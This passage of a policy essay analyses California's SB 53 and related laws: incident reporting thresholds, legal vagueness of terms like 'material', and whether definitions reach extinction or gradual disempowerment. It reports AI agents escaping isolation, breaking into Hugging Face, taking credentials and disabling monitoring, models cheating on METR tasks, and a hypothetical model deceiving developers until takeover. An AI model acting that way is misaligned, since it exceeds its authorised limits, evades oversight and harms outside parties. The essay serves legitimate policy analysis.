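The high bar for reporting reflects SB 53's origins. The bill was a compromise after the veto of SB 1047 and traded regulatory control for transparency, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Legislative staff called it a "light-touch" bill. If a company had to report every odd thing a model does, it would spend time on paperwork that its engineers could spend on the problem, and the state's Office of Emergency Services would have to read every report. Arnold and Llerena describe findings by the testing organization METR that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If each attempt had to be reported, a large developer might file thousands of reports a year, and an important one could easily get lost.

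The incidents in dispute are much rarer. If OpenAI did lose control of its agents 80 times, and each report took one employee three full days, the reports would take 240 working days. That is roughly one full-time job, which is little for a company of OpenAI's size. But the number of incidents depends on what OpenAI and the state counted as a loss of control, and a looser definition would raise it quickly.

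A second reason for caution is that reporting may put careful companies at a disadvantage. A developer that monitors its agents well will find more incidents than a careless one, and each finding could lead to a headline or a lawsuit. Arnold and Llerena would let companies combine their reports and remove identifying details. California already exempts incident reports from public records requests, and the California Legislature's text requires the emergency office to leave trade secrets and sensitive security details out of the summaries it sends to lawmakers and the governor. It also allows the office to accept a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict, so that companies need not report the same event twice.

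These drawbacks have to be weighed against the poor record of voluntary disclosure. Reuters found that companies had often revealed breakouts weeks or months after they happened, and sometimes only after outside researchers had discovered them. In July, KQED pointed out that the silence of Google DeepMind, Meta and others did not mean that nothing had happened there. NPR reported that by November, Meta had said its systems had also hacked into places they should not have. On September 16, OpenAI published a framework in which it promises to lean toward disclosure "even when significance is uncertain". That is a better standard than SB 53's, but OpenAI can withdraw it, and it does not bind anyone else.

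Lowering the reporting threshold would therefore be worthwhile as long as the reports stay short. Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring a brief notice for a broad category of events and more demanding disclosures for the narrow categories in today's laws. A company would send the notice immediately and the details after dealing with the incident, and it could report less urgent events in batches. They would keep loss of control and deception as sufficient reasons to report but would not require either for an event to be reportable.

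The remaining difficulty is defining which events count. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control. It also cites a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, which after four years still had no settled definition of the incidents it covers. Arnold and Llerena want an agency to be able to refine the definition over time. That would keep it current, but the delay under the 2022 law suggests that a legislature should put a usable first version in the statute instead of waiting for the agency.

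Covino and colleagues want Congress to ask AI companies a question that contains most of what such a version would need. It asks how often a company's agents have acted outside their authorized limits, for instance by leaving an isolated environment, entering a system without permission, obtaining credentials they weren't issued, or disabling monitoring. An engineer can answer this from computer records, without deciding what the model intended or how much its actions raised the risk of a catastrophe. The Hugging Face breach involved at least three of these four actions. To limit the number of notices, a law could require an immediate notice only when an agent reached somebody else's systems, and a quarterly count of the other incidents.

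Any such duty would still depend on the company noticing the incident. SB 53's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers an incident, so one that monitors its models badly gets more time than one that monitors them well. OpenAI took nine or ten days to find evidence of an escape that began around July 9, and the attorney general alleges that the company learned of the attack only because Hugging Face told it. A duty to monitor, which OpenAI has asked for, would close that gap if lawmakers combined it with a duty to report what the monitoring finds.

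## Whether the definitions are clear enough to enforce

The hardest question about reporting the Hugging Face breach was whether it had "materially" increased the risk of a catastrophe, and SB 53 does not define "materially". Critics of such laws say that companies need to know in advance what the law requires, and that phrases like "foreseeable and material risk", "no meaningful human oversight" and "evading the control" are too unclear to tell them.

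SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, but it does not specify when a risk is "material". Suppose a developer finds that its model, working alone, broke into a simulated hospital network in 3 of 200 attempts. A successful attack on real hospitals could kill more than 50 patients, which would meet the act's threshold for harm. The developer would still have to judge whether 3 successes in 200 against a simulated network make the real risk material. If it wrongly leaves the risk out of its summary, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. Including the risk would mean publishing a warning that a competitor with the same results may omit.

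### The dispute over SB 1047

Vague words mattered more in the vetoed SB 1047, because whether a company could release a model would have depended on them. Until August 2024, the bill required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause critical harm, which sounds like a promise about the outcome. Lawmakers then replaced this with "reasonable care", a standard that a developer could meet by acting as a careful company would, even if an accident still happened. Senator Wiener's office argued that centuries of court decisions had given "reasonable care" its meaning.

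The companies had objections to the bill besides its unclear wording. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, called the bill's thresholds arbitrary and shifting. Meta argued that developers would be reluctant to release open-weight models if they were held responsible for what other people did with them. OpenAI wanted Congress to regulate instead of the states, and Wiener replied that the company had not criticized what the bill would do. Anthropic asked for amendments, got some of them, and told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

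Newsom vetoed the bill mainly because of its scope. In his veto message, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes at length, he objected that the bill neglected smaller models and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of large systems. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing. He did not call any definition vague, although he said that consequences for bad actors "must be clear and enforceable".

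The bill's successor dropped the most contested phrases and kept others:

| Phrase in SB 1047 | What depended on it | In SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| "Reasonable care" | Whether a developer had done enough to prevent critical harm | Removed |
| "Unreasonable risk" | Whether a developer could release a model | Removed |
| Other grave harms "of comparable severity" | Whether an unlisted kind of disaster counted | Removed |
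| "Materially enabled" | Whether the model had contributed enough to the harm | Kept, as "materially contribute" |
| "Limited" human oversight | Whether a model had acted on its own | Narrowed to "no meaningful" oversight |

SB 53's own addition is the phrase "foreseeable and material risk". Anthropic, which supported the bill, used almost the same words in its letter to describe the risks covered, without objecting to them. The trade groups that opposed the bill in September 2025 made only a narrow objection to its language. They called the test for protected whistleblowing, a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk, "inherently subjective" and asked for a "brightline threshold". They argued that researchers often try new things and can honestly disagree about what is risky. The test does leave employers unsure which complaints the law protects, but a bright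 line would shift the uncertainty to employees, who would have to be right about the danger before speaking up.

### What American courts require

American courts can strike down a law that is too vague under the constitutional guarantee of due process. In *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), the Supreme Court explained that people need fair warning, and that officials need standards that stop them from enforcing a law according to their own preferences. The Court upheld a city's ban on noise that disturbed a school in session. It observed that "we can never expect mathematical certainty from our language" and found that the ordinary work of a school was enough to show what counted as a disturbance.

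Courts apply a looser vagueness test to business regulation. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Court upheld a rule requiring shops to have a license to sell items designed or marketed for use with illegal drugs. It reasoned that businesses can read the relevant law in advance and may be able to ask officials what it means. Courts tolerate more vagueness in laws with civil penalties than in those with criminal ones, and less where a law restricts speech. Most of these factors favor SB 53, whose fines are civil and fall only on large companies that can afford lawyers.

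*Johnson v. United States* (2015) would help a challenger more. A federal law lengthened prison sentences for people with earlier convictions for certain listed crimes, or for any other crime that presented a "serious potential risk of physical injury". To apply the clause about other crimes, judges had to imagine the ordinary version of each crime, estimate its danger and decide whether it was serious enough. The Court struck down the clause because it left unclear both how to make the estimate and how much risk was enough. SB 53 leaves the same two things unclear for the safety manager.

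But the Court did not cast doubt on laws that apply words like "substantial risk" to what a particular person did. The manager is judging an actual model and its test results, and the threshold of 50 casualties specifies the harm to look for. SB 1047 was more open to a vagueness challenge because its clause about harms "of comparable severity" followed a list of specific disasters, much as the clause in *Johnson* followed a list of crimes.

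In March 2026, a federal appeals court found that a vagueness challenge to similar wording in a California law would probably succeed (Smith, 2026, *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*). The Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, a 2022 law on children's privacy, barred online businesses from using a child's data in ways they knew, or had reason to know, were "materially detrimental" to the child's health or well-being. California offered clear examples of such harm, like using a child's data to recommend tobacco. Judge Smith replied that the difficult cases were sleep loss, distraction and hurt feelings, on which the law gave no guidance. The words "reason to know" did not fix the vagueness, because the law did not define the harm that a business was supposed to know about.

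SB 53 uses the word "material" as that law does, but describes the harm far more clearly. Fifty-one deaths are clearly a serious harm. Smith contrasted the children's law with a federal one about selling an ingredient of illegal drugs with "reasonable cause to believe" that someone will make drugs from it. A seller may be unsure what the buyer intends, but knows what harm the law is meant to prevent. The same is true of a developer that has to consider whether its model could help someone make a nerve agent.

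Other parts of the opinion are worse for the state. California borrowed the phrase "best interests of children" from family law, where judges have used it for decades. Smith replied that a family court applies the phrase to one child, with a full factual record, whereas the privacy law required businesses to judge in advance what would be good for every child who might use a service. SB 53 also requires developers to judge in advance, for millions of users.

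In 2024 the same judges had kept in place an order blocking another part of the children's law, which required businesses to report on the risks their services posed to children. They found that this duty regulated speech and that requiring businesses to give an opinion on "material detriment to children" was "vague and onerous". A challenger to SB 53 would quote that, because the act also makes companies write about risks. The state could answer that the children's reports had to consider harmful content, while SB 53's reports cover weapons, crimes and models escaping control. That answer is good but incomplete, because a model usually helps with a weapon by writing something, which is also content.

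### Legal certainty in the EU

EU law has a similar principle, called legal certainty. The EU's Court of Justice requires rules to be clear and precise enough for people to know their obligations, especially when breaking a rule can lead to a fine. In antitrust cases, it has accepted that a rule can be clear enough even if a company needs legal advice to foresee its effects.

That tolerance matters more for the EU AI Act than for SB 53. The Act's definition of systemic risk is vaguer, as scholars' competing readings show, and companies must reduce the risks it covers as well as disclose them. The safety manager's European colleague would therefore have to decide both whether to mention the hospital danger and whether the company had done enough to reduce it.

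Companies can get more guidance on the EU's AI Act than on California's SB 53. The European Commission publishes guidelines on the Act, and the Court of Justice has held that the Commission cannot depart from its own guidelines in a particular case without giving good reasons. A company can also argue that its model should be exempt and get a decision. In California, the attorney general enforces SB 53 but has no duty to explain it beforehand. This weakens one of the U.S. Supreme Court's reasons for being less lenient with businesses that challenge a law as vague, which is that they can clear up their doubts by asking.

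### Negligence, disclosure and good faith

Defenders of the definitions often reply that negligence law has used such words for generations. Drivers, doctors and builders must all guard against foreseeable harm, and courts manage to decide what that means. "Foreseeable" is easy to apply in the safety manager's case because her own test revealed the danger. A company that releases a model's weights might find the word clear but unwelcome, because it would prefer not to count what happens after strangers remove the safeguards. But people remove them so often that no developer could call it unforeseeable. The trade groups asked lawmakers to state that a developer isn't responsible for models that others have substantially modified, which would have changed the law more than clarified it.

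Negligence law is less help with "material". Securities law offers a better test, and it also deals with disclosure. In *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), a case about a company that had denied being in merger talks, the Supreme Court held that the importance of an uncertain event to investors depends on both its probability and its size. Suppose the manager's team puts the chance of a real hospital attack at 1 in 500 over the next year, with up to 300 deaths. Under this test, a court would probably call that risk material, since even a small chance of so many deaths matters to anyone deciding how to regulate the model. Smith's criticism of borrowed standards is also weaker against this test than against the family-law phrase, because companies already use the test in advance and for investors as a group.

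Another reply is that a duty to disclose needs less precision than a ban. This is convincing for the manager's decision on Friday. Adding a paragraph about the hospital test takes her a few hours, so when in doubt she can include it. Under SB 1047, she would have had to decide on the same evidence whether to hold back a product on which her company had spent hundreds of millions of dollars. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit, makes a similar point about another California law, which requires developers to summarize their training data. The group calls disclosure the lightest form of regulation and compares the law to an ingredient label requirement.

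Unlike an ingredient label, a risk assessment is a matter of judgment, and one expert might estimate a risk at one in 500 while another puts it at one in 50. SB 53 partly avoids this problem by asking a developer to summarize the assessments it has made, since what those assessments concluded is a matter of fact. The argument from disclosure also fails when a developer has a duty to act. A developer has to follow its own framework, and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed that a company's promises can be as unclear as a statute. The FRONTIER Act would use nearly the same definition to suspend a model. The suspension order would at least give the company fair warning by telling it exactly what to do, but an official who disliked a company could still use the vague definition to single it out.

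The last reply is that SB 53 protects a company's mistaken statements if they were reasonable and made in good faith. If the manager records the test, the 1-in-500 estimate and her reasons for thinking the danger too small to count, and publishes that conclusion, the company has a strong defense even if a court later disagrees. If she honestly believes the model is harmless but nobody tested it, her good faith may not be enough. The exception also covers only statements, so a company can't use it if it says nothing because it sincerely decided it had nothing to report.

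The phrase "meaningful human oversight" causes little difficulty for the person assessing a model before release. She does not have to decide whether a customer who approves commands in batches of 50 is supervising the model properly, because some customers will foreseeably leave it unsupervised, and she has to assess that case anyway. The phrase becomes important after an attack, when the company and the state have to agree on what kind of event it was.

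### Fixed rules and open standards

Legislators who want to remove such doubts can set numerical thresholds. In the mid-1990s Montana had no numerical daytime speed limit and required drivers to go no faster than was "reasonable and proper". An officer stopped a man driving at 85 miles per hour but could not say what speed would have been legal. In *State v. Stanko* (1998), the Montana Supreme Court found the law too vague, and the state went back to a numerical limit.

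A number would help the safety manager in the same way, but numbers in AI law can quickly become outdated, as critics of SB 1047's compute threshold warned. Newsom's expert group wanted governments to be able to replace such metrics altogether, which in California only the legislature can do. An open phrase such as "expert-level assistance", by contrast, doesn't need to be amended when models improve.

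Open phrases such as "material" may stay unclear because courts could have few chances to interpret them. Such phrases usually become clearer as judges apply them. Negligence law, for example, is workable because courts have decided many thousands of cases about careless drivers and doctors. Courts have decided no cases about AI catastrophes and may never see many, so the meaning of "material" could be as uncertain in 2036 as it is today.

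SB 53 uses numbers to define the size of a harm, a model and a company, but open words for likelihood and causation. This mix is sensible, but lawmakers could set a number for likelihood too. They could presume that a risk is material above, say, a 1-in-1,000 chance per year, and let the company or the attorney general argue otherwise. The EU's compute threshold already works as this kind of presumption. Companies would still dispute their estimates, as they can now, but they would know what they were estimating.

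The trade groups wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation before any fine. This would address the complaint about fair warning when a risk summary is missing a paragraph, because the attorney general's notice would tell the company what the law required. It would be a mistake for incident reports, because a company could miss the 15-day deadline and then take two more months to describe an attack that might still be going on.

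### Lawsuits over state AI laws

Neither a company nor the Justice Department appears to have sued to strike down SB 53 or the New York and Illinois laws, which take effect in January 2027. The closest precedent is a challenge to AB 2013, California's training-data law. Elon Musk's company xAI sued the state in December 2025 and argued, among other things, that the words "dataset" and "data point" were too vague. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that in March a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to suspend the law. He noted that xAI used "dataset" throughout its own complaint with apparent ease, and that a list of required topics can give fair warning without being complete.

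Developers who challenged SB 53 would face the same response, since they write about catastrophic risk and loss of control in their own frameworks. They could reply that they don't all use these terms to mean the same thing. Bernal's ruling was preliminary. He thought the record was too limited to settle the vagueness claim, and he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on free speech. He treated the disclosures as commercial speech, which gets less protection, because they help customers compare products. That reasoning fits SB 53 less well, since few people choose a chatbot based on its catastrophic risk. xAI appealed, and in July California asked the appeals court to uphold the decision, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

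On April 24, 2026, the Justice Department joined a different xAI lawsuit, which challenges a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes In Case Seeking To Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) describes this as apparently the first time the department had tried to invalidate a state AI law since President Trump's executive order of December 2025. The department argued that the law compels companies to discriminate. It did not base its case on the law's wording, which requires "reasonable care" against "reasonably foreseeable" risks. The discrimination argument does not obviously apply to a law about weapons and cyberattacks.

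One of xAI's own arguments would apply more easily to New York's act. According to the National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026), the company objects that Colorado is regulating conduct in other states, because its law applies to any AI system that affects even one Colorado resident. New York's act covers any frontier model that operates even partly in the state, so a developer in Texas could make much the same complaint.

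Other plaintiffs have targeted the companies instead. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reported that a coalition of online safety and consumer groups sued five leading AI developers on November 12, 2026, to halt further development. California's attorney general based his own suit against OpenAI partly on public nuisance law, which generally depends on whether an interference with the public is "unreasonable". The first major ruling on dangerous AI may therefore depend on a word even more open to interpretation than SB 53's "material".

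## Whether the definitions reach extinction and permanent loss of control

SB 53 leaves "material" undefined, but a real chance of human extinction would surely be material. Hundreds of AI researchers signed a public statement asking governments to make that danger a global priority, according to Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The California, New York and Illinois definitions of catastrophic risk don't mention extinction. They cover it only because an event that kills everyone also kills more than 50 people, and they include no test of whether humanity could recover.

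### The philosophers' definition

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half covers disasters that people survive. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord used the term for risks that threaten "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Humanity could lose that potential through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilization, or a permanent dystopia.

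The word "permanently" excludes some terrible events. For example, Bostrom classes a Nazi-style regime that lasts ten years as "endurable" because humanity could eventually recover. He adds that an endurable risk may still be very serious.

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012), Bostrom uses a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit to explain why he draws the line there. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and one that kills everyone. Most people see a larger difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much larger, because only the second would end human history, which might otherwise last another billion years. Bostrom calculates that if a billion people could live on Earth throughout that time, there would be at least 10^16 future lives of normal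 length. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth at least 100 million lives.

This arithmetic counts a possible future life as equal to a present one, which many people reject. Someone who counts only people now alive would still count extinction as about eight billion deaths, but would agree with the majority about Parfit's wars.

### Scale and permanence in the state laws

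If a developer finds that its model is equally likely to contribute to an attack that seriously injures 51 people and to a pandemic that kills everyone, SB 53 classifies both as catastrophic risks. The developer owes the same assessment and published summary for each, and faces the same maximum penalty. SB 53 doesn't require the developer to give the pandemic more weight, as a sensible company would.

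Scholars who study global catastrophe use far higher thresholds. *Extinction of the human species* cites one proposal of 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, and another of the death of a tenth of the world's population. Among the American bills, the FRONTIER Act comes closest to taking scale into account, because evaluators would weigh the size of a model's catastrophic risk against its benefits.

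No state law's definition depends on whether the harm can be undone. An attack that seriously injures 60 people counts even if they all recover within a year, while a self-copying system that can never be removed does not count if the worst foreseeable damage is $900 million. The EU's Code of Practice does have developers consider how hard a harm is to reverse, and the 2025 International AI Safety Report defined loss of control partly by the lack of a "clear path to regaining control".

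| Outcome | State laws | Federal act of 2022 | Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|
| A toxin seriously injures 51 people, who all recover | Catastrophic | Neither catastrophic nor existential | Not existential |
| An engineered pandemic kills 99 percent of people, and the survivors rebuild | Catastrophic | Globally catastrophic | Not existential |
| An engineered pandemic kills everyone | Catastrophic | Existential | Existential |
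| People permanently lose influence over their institutions, with no casualties | Not catastrophic | Arguably globally catastrophic | Existential, if the loss is drastic |

The table assumes that a model gave expert help with the toxin and the pandemics. Its second row shows the main drawback of using permanence as a legal test. When the pandemic ends, nobody can say whether the survivors will rebuild, and a court might have to wait centuries to find out. Lawmakers could avoid this by asking whether anyone knows how to reverse the harm, which a company can answer before it releases a model.

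### Losing control without a casualty

The last row describes the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) that people could permanently lose control of their future even if AI improved slowly and no system ever tried to seize power.

They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. About 60 percent of American GDP goes to labor, and consumers, who mostly earn their money by working, account for about 70 percent of spending. If AI does the same work better and more cheaply, companies that insist on human workers and managers lose business to those that don't. Less money then goes to workers, so their choices as consumers matter less. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. Those companies can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder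 for voters to reverse the process.

In the milder version, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people might be richer than today because of investments or government payments, but their share of economic decisions shrinks toward zero. In the absolute version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and many people can no longer afford necessities.

The milder version meets none of the criteria in the state definitions, because nobody dies or loses property and no model commits a crime or evades its developer. The absolute version could kill billions of people and still fall outside them, because unaffordable food is not a listed cause and the deaths would not come from a single incident. Even the EU Code's definition of loss of control fits badly, because each company could still direct, modify and shut down its own models, although a company that did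 so would lose to its competitors. The Code also has each developer assess its own models, but no single model would cause the outcome.

The argument is open to serious doubt. The critique *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume AI will keep advancing without interruption while people lose power. If progress stalled while companies still needed people for much of their work, the protection that Kulveit and colleagues describe would survive. Also, the labor share of income has stayed near 60 percent for more than a century, through several waves of automation. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left the harder thinking to people, whereas AI may take over that thinking too.

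Even if Kulveit and colleagues are right about gradual disempowerment, a law about incidents is the wrong way to address it. Every step could be an ordinary decision, such as a bank replacing its call center with AI, and no assessment of a single model would show where the danger began. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. They suggest estimating how much influence people have lost, which is a job for a government rather than an AI company.

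### The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which became law on December 23, 2022, defines existential risk in the US Code as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". It defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Its list of example threats includes nuclear war, pandemics, supervolcanoes and "emerging technologies", but does not name AI.

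The act defines existential risk more narrowly than the philosophers do, because a permanent dystopia with survivors would count only as a global catastrophe. An earlier Senate version, summarized in ProPublica's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), also covered events that "destroy" civilization. Congress dropped the word, but this probably matters little, since destroying a civilization also harms it.

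The act places duties on officials, not companies, so no one has had to use its definitions to settle a dispute over a fine or a product. The secretary of homeland security, working with the head of FEMA, had to send Congress a report within a year and must send another every ten years. Each report must include expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, a list of threats that includes very unlikely ones, and any recommended legislation. The secretary must also add a strategy to federal disaster plans for meeting people's basic needs after a catastrophe.

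The department and FEMA commissioned *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) from RAND, a research organization. It appeared around the end of October 2024, when RAND announced it in *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024), about ten months after the act's deadline for the first report. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* estimates that a very large asteroid strikes about once every 10 million years and that a supervolcano erupts about once every 15,000 years. It gives no figure for AI, calls the likelihood of an AI catastrophe "deeply uncertain" and reports little empirical evidence and little rigorous modeling.

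Willis and colleagues treat AI mainly as something that makes other dangers worse, such as nuclear war and pandemics, because it has no physical force of its own. They found too little evidence to conclude that AI would cause a global catastrophe in the period they studied. That was reasonable in 2024, but AI agents have since broken into outside companies without being instructed to, so the next assessment will have more evidence to consider. Under the ten-year schedule, it is not due until December 2033.

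The assessment is broader than the act in one respect. Willis and colleagues consider well-being and stable institutions as well as deaths, and include harm that builds up slowly, for instance as operators hand critical infrastructure over to AI. Benjamin Boudreaux, a member of the team, told a RAND panel that AI might be "a slow-moving catastrophe" that weakens people's institutions and agency. The federal study therefore covers gradual disempowerment, which the act's definition of existential risk leaves out.

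### Why fines cannot deter extinction

Fines and damages deter carelessness because a company expects to pay them after causing harm. After human extinction, there would be no court to order payment and nobody to pay or receive it. *Existential Risks* similarly says in a footnote that only a fool would bet on human extinction, because nobody could collect the winnings.

Suppose courts value each death at $10 million, and a company's model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing 1,000 people. The company's expected liability is $10 million, so it has a financial reason to spend up to that much on removing the danger. If the model instead has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone, the expected liability is zero because no one would be left to sue. Liability then gives the company no reason to spend anything on removing a danger that is millions of times worse.

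Liability stops adding deterrence well before extinction. If each death is valued at $10 million, a million deaths would cost $10 trillion. A company worth $1 trillion could pay only a tenth of that before going bankrupt, so the threat of a larger judgment would add nothing. Executives also want to stay alive, but each bears only a tiny share of the harm, and anyone who believes that a rival will build the same model anyway may see little point in holding back.

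Bostrom concludes that governments can't manage existential risks by trial and error, because "there is no opportunity to learn from errors". They have to act beforehand and accept the cost of precautions that may turn out to be unnecessary. His example is the first atomic bomb test, which some people feared might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know this was impossible, but Bostrom counts it as a real risk given what people knew at the time. A law about extinction would likewise have to hold a company to what it could have known before release, as SB 53 does by covering only "foreseeable" risks.

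Any penalty therefore has to apply to something that happens while people are still alive to impose it. SB 53's fines for unpublished assessments and broken frameworks qualify, but the maximum of $1 million is trivial next to the danger. A power to suspend a model, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, does more because it doesn't depend on the company considering what it might later have to pay. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) favors more modest near-term steps, such as disclosure programs and legal protection for researchers. These also work before a catastrophe, if somebody acts on what they reveal.

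Advance duties depend on estimates, and estimates of tiny risks are easy to get wrong. Suppose a developer calculates that its model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the analysis is seriously flawed. If the real risk in that case is one in a hundred, the overall risk is about 11 in a million, and most of it comes from the possible flaw. Bostrom uses this kind of reasoning to argue that the chance of error often dominates when a risk is small and poorly understood. This is a good reason to have outsiders check the developer's work. Of the three states, only Illinois requires an outside check, and it requires only an audit.

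### Should the law name extinction?

The argument for leaving extinction out of the definitions is that low thresholds already cover the early stages of larger disasters. A model that could help someone start a pandemic could also help poison 51 people, so a company that looks for the smaller danger will find the larger one. A state that learns of a 60-casualty attack can act before anyone attempts something worse.

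Another reason is that these outcomes are hard to define precisely. Willis and colleagues note that some researchers count humanity as extinct once fewer than 5,000 people remain, while others require zero. Lost potential is even harder to define. Greaves (2023) surveys several definitions in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* and finds that the concept is not completely clear. Philosophers disagree, for example, about whether a catastrophe must destroy humanity's potential or need only lower the expected value of its future. Under a world dictatorship with a 10 percent chance of falling, people would still have the potential to recover, but their prospects would be much worse.

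Bostrom's categories could also produce results that legislators don't intend. He counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, including a case where a stable global regime blocks further technological change, so a permanent worldwide ban on advanced AI might qualify. His estimate of future lives would cause a similar problem in the FRONTIER Act's test, which weighs benefits against risks. A developer could claim that its model lowered the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, count that as 100 million lives saved, and use that figure to justify almost any danger to people now alive.

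Supporters of narrow laws also argue that the word "extinction" would lose votes because it makes a bill look like science fiction. A RAND scientist writing in Scientific American considers pandemics and nuclear war more "real, tangible" concerns than extinction by AI, and doubts that killing every person would be easy. There is little evidence about how the word affects votes. In 2022, Congress enacted a definition of existential risk that refers to human extinction, but the act containing it imposed no requirements on companies and passed as part of a much larger defense law.

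The opposing view is that laws with thresholds suited to industrial accidents misdirect safety work. A safety team with a month available can satisfy SB 53 by studying attacks that would injure 60 people, while neglecting an unlikely threat to all of humanity. The argument about early stages also assumes that the largest disasters have smaller versions. This is true of biological weapons, but a system that deceived its developers until it could take over would cause no casualties beforehand, and gradual disempowerment might never cause any.

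On September 16, 2026, twenty advocacy groups and five individuals tried to bring existential risk into the Senate's negotiations. Their letter to the Senate's leaders warned of "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity" and asked for binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and room for states to go further than Congress. The signatories included the Future of Life Institute, the Institute for Family Studies, Consumer Reports, and Alex Bores, who wrote New York's law, which does not define existential risk.

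The letter used "existential" as a reason to legislate and did not ask the Senate to define it. That may be the right use of the word, because mandatory standards and audits would help against extinction whether or not a bill mentions it, but it leaves auditors with no instruction to look for the largest dangers first. A short addition to the existing definitions would fix this. It could require a developer that has identified a catastrophic risk to state whether the harm could spread worldwide and whether there would be a known way to stop it once it began. Neither question requires a theory of humanity's potential, and it would be useful for the regulator to learn that a company can't answer the second.
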